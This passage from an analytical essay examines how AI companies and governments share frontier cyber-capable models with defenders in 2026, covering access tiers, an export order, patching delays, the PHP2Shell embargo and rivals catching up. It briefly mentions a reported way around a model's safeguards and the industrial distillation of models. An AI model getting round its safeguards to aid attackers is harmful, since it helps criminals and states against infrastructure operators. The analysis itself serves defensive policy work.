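In October Anthropic launched a program to help protect organisations like the water utility. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Sabin (2026) describes in *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*, works through companies that already protect power grids and water systems. Anthropic gives these companies models, threat research and on-site engineers, and the companies find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The founding partners include Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise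 in industrial security, and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers.

The 2025 framework recommends much the same route. However, Sabin points out that Anthropic hadn't said who would pay for the computing, or how the partners would test fixes without interrupting the water or power supply. A small utility would presumably want to know both before signing up.

### OpenAI's levels of permission

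OpenAI lets in many more people and varies what each may do. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it set out to expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the standard model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

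By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI illustrated with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but it wouldn't attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the third level, built the tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy.

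OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly more skilled than GPT-5.5, so it differed mainly in that it refused fewer requests. OpenAI's safeguards still blocked requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems, even from vetted users. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins.

How well these rules work depends on how much OpenAI knows about its users, because a company testing its own server and a criminal attacking that server would type much the same request. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have permission.

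Since May OpenAI has run its security work under the name Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general-purpose models and removes safeguards that would hinder tasks such as investigating a break-in, according to The Hacker News (2026). Daybreak Red adds specialised models for simulating attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that by September thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using one or the other.

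A separate partner scheme lets approved security companies build the models into products for their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) explains. Those customers may benefit without applying to OpenAI themselves.

In September, OpenAI announced the $1 billion subsidy mentioned in the title of Pogorelec's article. It is for defenders with small budgets, including water systems, electricity grids, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. The subsidy is credit for OpenAI's products, which the company wants recipients to use up within six months, and it comes with training and technical support. Credit presumably costs OpenAI less than the same amount in cash, and it builds a customer base. Still, it is a large increase on the $1 million in help that OpenAI had offered after attacks on American water systems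 in the summer.

OpenAI started the subsidy in the United States and promised to extend it to partner countries. On 23 September it offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government for defending civilian infrastructure. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* that Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, outlined at the announcement how his country would use it. Most of the tasks he described were routine, such as sorting thousands of log entries after an incident, and the main benefit was speed. Ukraine faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year.

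OpenAI will give Ukraine free access to the Daybreak system, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The article quotes Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who thinks technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data they get in return. Data about Russian attacks would help OpenAI improve its products, and would also be useful to any intelligence service the company chose to share it with.

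GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, went to a much smaller group. Only a few approved Daybreak Red customers got it at first, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability, up from "High" for its predecessor (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026), so the narrower release is what the 2025 framework would recommend. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

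TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) gives the price as $100 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In June the Chinese company DeepSeek was charging $3.48 for the same amount of output from its open-weight model V4 Pro.

Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking. So by late 2026 three American companies were each deciding separately who counted as a defender. An applicant rejected by one can apply to the other two, which protects honest applicants from arbitrary refusals but also gives an impostor three chances to get access.

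### Who is left out

Small operators often can't use a model even if a developer gives them access. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as "trailing-edge organisations", which run essential systems but have spent too little on security for years and can't match what banks pay for skilled staff. Obscurity has protected them because human hackers were scarce and usually had better targets, but that protection will weaken as AI makes attacks cheaper. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied market.

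Price is also an obstacle. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They add that hospitals and utilities run all day and can't stop to install every patch. These organisations need advice on which flaws matter most and how to shield machines they can't update yet.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if people spend the time making and distributing a vaccine. They want governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit particular workplaces, and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, already does some of this. It is spending over $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, and one team is building digital replicas of hospitals to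 test them in.

Among military systems, Ee and Kraprayoon give top priority to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Of everything early access might protect, NC3 is the most relevant to a first strike, and its protection will be the hardest for outsiders to verify.

Open-source maintainers write code that almost everybody uses, often in their spare time. Attackers recently slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent tools depend on, and used it to steal login details. OpenAI offers selected maintainers its Codex Security scanner and some free credit. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends projects free, regular reports on their flaws, with suggested fixes. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports first, so some will be wrong, and a volunteer has to work out which. A project with one overworked maintainer may benefit more from a second maintainer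 than from free scanning.

Whole countries have also been left out. By early June, the UK's AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic had offered the EU access, and OpenAI had decided to give its cyber model to the European Commission. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most other governments and central banks had no such access and might come to depend on American companies for their security. The day before the paper was published, Anthropic announced an expansion to over 15 countries, but this still left many without access.

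Chatham House thinks that middle powers can either align with the United States or China, in the hope that a company there will give them access to its models, or coordinate with each other. Alignment is quicker, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Coordination would mean sharing information about threats, setting up cross-border rapid-response teams, and bargaining with the AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House prefers coordination, but a bloc without a leading model would still have to persuade somebody to share one, and Chatham House accepts that the next big advance in hacking ability will probably come from the United States or China.

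### The June export order

Nine days after Chatham House gave that warning about alignment, a very similar case arose. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. American defenders in Project Glasswing therefore lost Mythos 5 too, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

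Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. By Anthropic's account, this had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If that is right, the government withdrew the model over a task that defenders do every day. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government had not set out its own evidence.

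The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but that this order didn't meet that standard.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said this was the first time a government had told a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). He expected governments to reconsider which companies they rely on, and to look at models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the stronger Chinese developers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

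Institutions in Japan and South Korea had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing. After the order, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, though another order could cut off OpenAI's models in the same way. In South Korea, Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, said the country should become as self-reliant as it could.

At about the same time, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and said that a few people should not be able to take frontier AI away by making rules. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day. Chinese models were already popular for their low prices. The week before, the four most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

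The suspension did not end Glasswing, which Shao describes as operating in November, but it may have done longer-lasting damage to trust. An allied bank or power company now has to plan for losing its best defensive tool overnight, possibly during a crisis, when it needs the tool most. It could switch to open-weight models, which nobody can take away, but attackers can download those too, so it would have no head start. The order also makes it harder to present early access as a neutral public service, because rival governments could take it as evidence that Glasswing answers to Washington.

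### Who should decide

There is a good practical case for letting the companies choose the defenders. They know their models best, they can cut off a user within minutes, and they moved quickly in 2026. About 50 organisations were already using Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model. A company can also admit foreign partners without negotiating a treaty.

Most objections concern AI developers' limited knowledge and commercial motives. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers can't see classified intelligence about threats and don't know which obscure programs a power grid or a military mission depends on. Commercial motives may also distort their choice of who gets access, because security is a growing market for AI companies and some of the defenders who apply are their competitors. The 2025 framework suggests having an independent body vet applicants in such cases. Ee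 and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about how dangerous its model is.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to lead. They call Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber important steps but think they concentrate too much on handing out models. They argue that the company schemes find flaws faster than hospitals and utilities can deal with them, favour expensive models when cheaper ones would do, and appear to involve federal agencies and infrastructure operators less than they should. Each added partner also gives spies another place to steal access from.

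Under one proposal, the White House would set up a task force to decide which federal systems and infrastructure operators need help most. Officials would then negotiate agreements with AI developers that cover future models as well as current ones, so defenders don't have to reapply after every release. The government would also use AI to find and fix flaws in the software it owns. This last step is the hardest to dispute, because nobody else has the code or is responsible for repairing it.

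The June order is the obvious objection to the rest. A government that can guarantee access can also withdraw it in an afternoon, and agencies seldom put new tools into use faster than companies do. But the order applied to a company's programme, which the government did not run. Officials running their own programme, with named hospitals and power companies depending on it, might have been slower to shut it down.

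Government leadership has a more serious drawback, which is that it could increase the danger of a first strike. The proposed task force would include the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Agency, which also spies on foreign networks, would be one of the two agencies leading the plan for automated attack testing. An AI system that tests American networks by breaking into them could also be used to break into foreign ones. A rival would therefore have good reason to see the whole programme as preparation for attack.

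Keeping the companies in charge doesn't entirely solve this. The US government also had access to Mythos, and Chatham House reports that an executive order in early June asked developers to let federal agencies test new models for 30 days before release. If developers comply, a government that might use a model to attack could have it before most defenders do. In 2025, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues had suggested that developers agree to give major software makers a standard head start, perhaps 90 days. A public rule like that would reassure a rival more than a testing period for the government alone.

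The best arrangement is probably for governments to pay for help to small operators and fix their own software, while an organisation without a hacking unit decides who gets the strongest models. For now that means the companies that build them, but an independent accrediting body would have fewer conflicts of interest.

Other developers want as little gatekeeping as possible. OpenAI argues for broad distribution with safeguards that vary by user, and Z.ai publishes its models. Wide release reaches the utilities and volunteers that selective programmes miss. It also spares honest researchers the refusals that many were getting from leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). And it treats every country alike, which should appeal to governments that fear being disadvantaged by someone else's lead.

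The main argument against releasing a model to everyone at once is that attackers would get it too. AI now finds flaws faster than people can patch them, so a simultaneous release would probably favour attackers at first. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after release. Anthropic admits that no company can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so even a public model with restrictions will give some help to the people it is supposed to exclude.

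These positions differ largely over what to do in the first six to eight months, because restrictions lose most of their value once open-weight models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon put those models about eight months behind the best closed ones, a little more than Barry's estimate. Under the 2025 framework, a developer should consider promoting a capability widely once open models match it, since restricting it by then mostly hinders defenders. It makes sense to start with the software makers whose fixes reach the most machines, in every country, and to widen access well before the open-weight models arrive, because a water utility that gets its first useful tool in the seventh month will have very little time to use it.

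## The race between patching and the spread of the same capability

A head start protects defenders only if they install fixes before attackers have a model of similar ability. That depends on how long defenders take to turn a discovery into an installed fix, and how long rivals and open-weight models take to match the restricted model. If fixing takes longer than catching up, defenders with early access mostly just learn how others will soon be able to attack them.

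### From discovery to installation

To fix a software flaw, somebody has to discover it, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. AI has made discovery much faster, but the later stages have not sped up as much.

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic published the first results of Project Glasswing. In about a month, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many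 as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6.

The May results don't include how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but they mention some signs of faster patching. For example, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

The detailed figures come from a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as rated, so the model often overstated the severity of real flaws.

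Checking is slow because a person has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, find out whether someone has already fixed it and write a report that a busy maintainer can use. By then, reviewers had checked 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious.

Reporting adds the next delay. By convention, the finder tells the maintainers privately and waits 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Many maintainers were already flooded with poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those by May.

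This leaves a growing stock of flaws that Anthropic knows about and the maintainers don't. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so may be duplicates or too minor to fix, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many real ones. Anyone who stole the list would have a large supply of zero-days, and a rival government could reasonably wonder whether American intelligence agencies had a copy.

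Patching is the slowest stage that Anthropic measures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for reported and patched flaws on the day the company began publishing them, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
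| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. The figures for the two dates aren't strictly comparable, because the November ones include findings from other Claude models. Anthropic also thinks it misses some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

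Companies that fix their own code can move much faster, because they don't have to write to a volunteer and wait for an answer. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its scanning product, customers used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Outsiders have questioned the open-source figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match shows that Anthropic didn't invent the finding afterwards, but not that the finding was important.

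In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger in early September for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws. The results are good evidence that discovery has sped up, but the headline counts probably overstate the number of dangerous flaws, perhaps by a factor of two.

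Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Installing a fix often takes even longer than releasing one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Jeff Williams of Contrast Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* that discovery now happens on an industrial scale, but most organisations still fix things "at human speed".

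### How a patch reveals its flaw

Releasing a patch starts a second race, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 64-letter name but doesn't check the length of the names people enter. The maintainers add a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new line and can guess that a long name makes the old version misbehave. Withholding the source code doesn't prevent this, because tools can compare the finished programs. Machines without the update are then easier to attack than they were before its release.

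Maintainers of important software therefore often use an *embargo*. They secretly give the patch to the largest operators and distributors, who prepare it for their users, and everyone releases it at the same moment. The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested this system. PHP is a programming language that about 70% of websites use, and two related flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in.

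The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024. A developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out of space at the wrong moment, but nobody knew how an attacker could use this. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking old programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and work stopped and restarted for months.

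The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says later reports made the full danger clear. On 11 August the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a working way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The fix came out 71 days later, on 21 October.

Two teams found the same fault on the same day, which is worrying. If defenders with similar tools find the same flaws, attackers with those tools probably will too. The overlap also suggests that a state can't count on keeping a zero-day to itself for long.

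The embargo held until about two days before the planned release. Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released a version containing the fix. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user still waited for it.

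Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of working exploits justified releasing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that releasing early was wrong. However, Amazon says in a statement quoted by Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, that someone tried the exploit on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of it. This gives some support to Lorenc's worry, but releasing early protected Chainguard's own customers while putting everyone else at greater risk. From 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the official release, Amazon saw more exploit code and several apparently separate groups trying to use it.

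Large hosting companies such as DreamHost, which patched its whole network, then updated quickly. Many smaller operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution.

Others had no patch to install, because the fix covered only PHP 8.2 and later, the versions the project still supports. Greig cites an analysis that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running unsupported versions. Cisco's Talos security team estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

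Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale shortly after the patches came out, but few attempts are known to have succeeded. The worst known case was an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. Researchers at the security company Dream found traces of it on 25 October, four days after the release.

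Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the embargo with preventing a wave of attacks, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. One explanation is that the exploit needs the server to handle requests in a predictable order, which a busy website doesn't do. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the project patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete. Even operators who had installed the October fix had to update again.

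### How soon others catch up

Early guesses greatly overestimated how far Anthropic's closest competitor was behind. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, but OpenAI previewed a comparable model within about a month. In June, after that preview, Anthropic still forecast that many other companies would take 6 to 12 months to reach the same level. OpenAI's speed doesn't refute that forecast, which covers many companies, some of them perhaps without safeguards.

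Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, its partners had little or no head start in discovery. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* supports the claim about exploits. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The partners therefore probably had a real head start in building exploits and a shorter one in finding flaws.

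Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security company Corridor, estimated in April that open-weight models would catch up with the best closed models in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The estimates in earlier sections put the lag at six to eight months. If that lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October and December 2026.

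But if open-weight models trail the normal trend by six or seven months, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, they would take 13 or 14 months to match it, until May or June 2027. This later estimate assumes that Mythos was a one-off jump. OpenAI's quick success suggests that the whole field sped up, so the earlier estimate is safer for planning.

A hostile state could have a comparable model sooner than the public does. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have such capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Published models show only the minimum that China can do, because a company or an intelligence service there may have a better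 model that it hasn't released.

Copying could shorten the delay further. In September, the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers. Limiting a model to approved users should make this harder, because a copier can't just open an account and send it millions of questions, but the limit doesn't help if the copier steals a partner's login.

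On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that AI will transform both attack and defence, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." This describes how fast the threat is changing in general, although it is sometimes read as an estimate of when rivals will catch up. The Australian summary, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), says more specifically that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Defenders may therefore have less time for each patch even if rivals take as long as expected to build a comparable model.

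Nine months is a reasonable, if slightly optimistic, estimate of defenders' head start against criminals who depend on open-weight models. The head start against China could be close to zero. Defenders outside the early-access programmes have no head start against the leader's own government if it can use the model from the first day.

### How many flaws remain

A simple formula combines the two delays. Suppose a set of systems contains N flaws. Defenders find a share f of them at the start, and install the fixes after an average delay of d months. If each known flaw has the same chance of being fixed in any month, the number left after T months is

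N[1 − f(1 − e^(−T/d))].

The expression in the inner brackets is the share of known flaws that defenders have fixed by time T. With N = 10,000 and f = 0.8, defenders find 8,000 flaws. At T = 9 months, about 2,400 of the 10,000 flaws remain unfixed if the average delay is 3 months, and about 7,500 if it is 24 months.

The formula also indicates which improvement would help most:

| Average delay | Flaws left after 9 months | If defenders find every flaw | If the head start doubles or the delay halves |
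|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,400 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 24 months | 7,500 | 6,900 | 5,800 |

Organisations that patch quickly gain most from a better model, because their main remaining problem is undiscovered flaws. Slow organisations gain little, since even a perfect scanner would remove only about 600 more of their flaws, while installing fixes twice as fast would remove about 1,700. This supports Anthropic's plan to shift its help from finding flaws to getting them fixed. It also suggests that a longer head start would help a water company more than a browser maker.

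Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines, are close to the 24-month case. A bad update could cut off the water supply or damage a machine, so the manufacturer has to test each patch carefully, and the operator then has to wait until it can shut the equipment down. If the manufacturer takes a year to produce a tested patch and the plant closes for maintenance every two years, the patch will wait another year on average, for a total of 24 months. These figures are illustrative, and some operators do much better. Others can't patch at all, because their equipment is decades old and its maker no longer supports it. CSIS lists industrial control systems among the fragile parts of American cybersecurity, along with small businesses and open-source projects.

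Nuclear command systems probably have some of the same problems. They include old, custom-built equipment, and operators can't easily switch off an early-warning network to install an update. They may have better staff and far more money than a water company, but outsiders can't tell how quickly they are patched. CSIS mentions a report that Mythos could break into the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If that is even partly true, finding the flaws is not the main obstacle there either.

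Open-source software seems to fall between the two cases. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have been unfixed after more than five months. Under the formula, that implies an average delay of at least 11 months before a patch is available, not counting the time users take to install it. Many of the reports concern minor flaws or unchecked findings, and Anthropic misses some patches, so the delay for serious flaws is probably shorter than 11 months, though it is unlikely to be as short as two weeks.

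The number of flaws left is only a rough guide to the danger, since an attacker may need just one. If a network started with ten of the flaws and defenders fixed each one independently, it would have a 6% chance of having none left after nine months with the 3-month delay, and about a one-in-a-million chance with the 24-month delay. Real fixes often arrive together in one update, which improves the odds. Partial patching hinders a state planning a first strike more than it hinders a criminal, because the state needs to get into particular systems at a particular time, while the criminal can look for any network that is still open. This is especially true if a fix removes a flaw that the state's stored exploits rely on.

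### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that most research on whether AI favours attackers or defenders describes only the best defenders. Google can use AI agents to find flaws in its code and fix them before release. But most companies are trailing-edge organisations, like the hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon describe. In the UK survey, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

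This neglect may have been a sensible gamble while skilled attackers were scarce. They were scarce partly because many people with the right skills could earn a good living in legal software jobs. Murphy and Stone, like Ee and Kraprayoon, expect cheaper attacks to end that protection. They also expect AI to help attackers build exploits sooner, so a company that improves to the standard of today's best defenders may still be too slow. They expect many organisations to invest only after serious damage, because companies have tended to raise security spending after an attack rather than before.

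This argument applies less directly to states than to criminals, who choose targets for profit. A government that wants to disrupt a country's electricity in a war will attack a utility whether or not the attack is profitable. But states also have a limited number of skilled hackers, and AI could let them prepare attacks on hundreds of small utilities at once. That would make an opening strike on civilian infrastructure more practical, although it wouldn't prevent nuclear retaliation.

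### Does defence win in the long run?

Anthropic hopes that Project Glasswing will eventually lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made the theoretical case for this in a 2019 analysis, which Murphy and Stone summarise. They found that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, but software that doesn't change contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who looks hard enough may find them all.

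In a simple model, the attacker and defender each independently find a share x of the flaws, and the defender immediately fixes all the ones it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, which are a share x(1 − x) of the total. That share is 9% when x is 10%, rises to 25% when x is 50%, and falls back to 9% when x is 90%. So as both sides' tools improve, the attacker has more usable flaws at first and fewer later.

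However, this assumes immediate repair. If the defender installs only a share g of its fixes in time, the attacker can use x(1 − gx). With the 24-month delay and nine-month head start from earlier, g is about 31%, and the attacker's share rises from 10% to 42% to 65% as x goes from 10% to 50% to 90%. There is a turning point only if g is above one half, so better tools for both sides keep making things worse for an organisation that installs less than half of its fixes in time.

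New features and some patches also introduce new flaws into software. CSIS notes that some experts warn of vulnerabilities in over 10% of AI-generated code. But many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to check code before they release it, and flaws fixed at that stage don't have to be patched on users' systems later. This is the most promising route to a lasting advantage, though it will help new software long before it helps older equipment such as a 20-year-old pump controller.

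Each stronger model also restarts the race. Mozilla searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, and two versions later Mythos Preview found 271 more vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many a still better model would find. Companies such as Mozilla may well win eventually, because they can search their code again with every new model and send the fixes to users automatically.

Organisations that are slow to patch need protection that doesn't depend on any single patch arriving in time. Anthropic's advice includes stricter default settings, a second login step and detailed logs that help catch intruders. An operator can also take equipment offline if it doesn't need the internet, and keep manual controls that staff know how to use. A water company can do most of this without access to a frontier model, and so can a government that no American AI company will accept as a partner.

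## Sharing defences with a rival

A leading state can help a rival repair its systems without giving it the model that found the flaws. Help can range from a patch that anyone can download to the model itself. More generous help usually protects the rival better, but it also gives the rival more to attack with and reveals more about the leader.

### What a leader could share

The table runs from the least revealing kind of help to the most.

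| What the leader shares | What the rival gains | What it could use to attack | What the leader reveals | Practice between the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes to software both sides use | Safer copies of that software | The flaw, on machines without the fix | Little beyond the flaw | Routine |
| Reports of flaws in the rival's own software | Repairs that shared fixes don't provide | The flaw, if other countries use the software | That it has examined the software, and how well | Private researchers do it |
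| Detection signatures | Earlier warning of known attacks | A test for its own hacking tools | What it can detect, and sometimes how | Security firms publish many |
| A scanning service | Flaws it couldn't find itself | Flaws in any program the service accepts | How skilled the model is | No known example |
| Supervised model access | A skilled assistant for its engineers | Exploits, and answers for training a copy | The model's skill and the gaps in its safeguards | Requested and refused |
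| Model weights | Permanent use of the whole model | Everything the model can do | The model itself | Chinese companies publish theirs |

Sharing fixes doesn't require diplomacy, because the maker of a widely used product can't easily fix it for one country only. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox reach users in China as well as the United States. Open-source projects publish their code, so a Chinese company can copy a fix to the Linux operating system on the day it appears. Withholding updates from China would also leave millions of vulnerable machines that criminals could use to attack everyone else. However, a public fix also helps attackers, as with PHP2Shell.

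China benefits less from shared fixes as it replaces foreign software with its own. Many Chinese operating systems derive from Linux, so repairs to Linux still reach them eventually. But a repair to Windows doesn't help an office that has stopped using Windows, and neither kind of repair fixes a control program that a Chinese engineer wrote for one power station.

A leader could fill this gap by reporting flaws in software that only its rival uses. Suppose an American company finds a flaw in a Chinese program for running electrical substations and tells the manufacturer, which repairs it. The repair makes China's grid safer without helping China attack anyone else, because no other country runs the program. The United States loses a possible way into that grid, the kind of advantage China fears. But China can't tell how many other flaws the Americans have kept secret. If they knew of 100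 and reported 80, the remaining 20 might still be enough for an attack. Chinese officials might also ask why an American company was studying their substations.

A *detection signature* is a pattern that lets security software recognise a known attack, such as a fragment of malicious code or the address of a server that the attackers use. Security companies publish many signatures, but a government could also share unpublished ones with a rival, say for a gang that extorts hospitals in both countries. The rival's hackers could then test their own tools against the signatures and alter any that were detected. A signature can also reveal where the government got it. If a piece of code was only ever on one machine, the rival learns that the government was watching that machine. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to share the signatures of their own tools, which are the ones a rival would most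 like to have.

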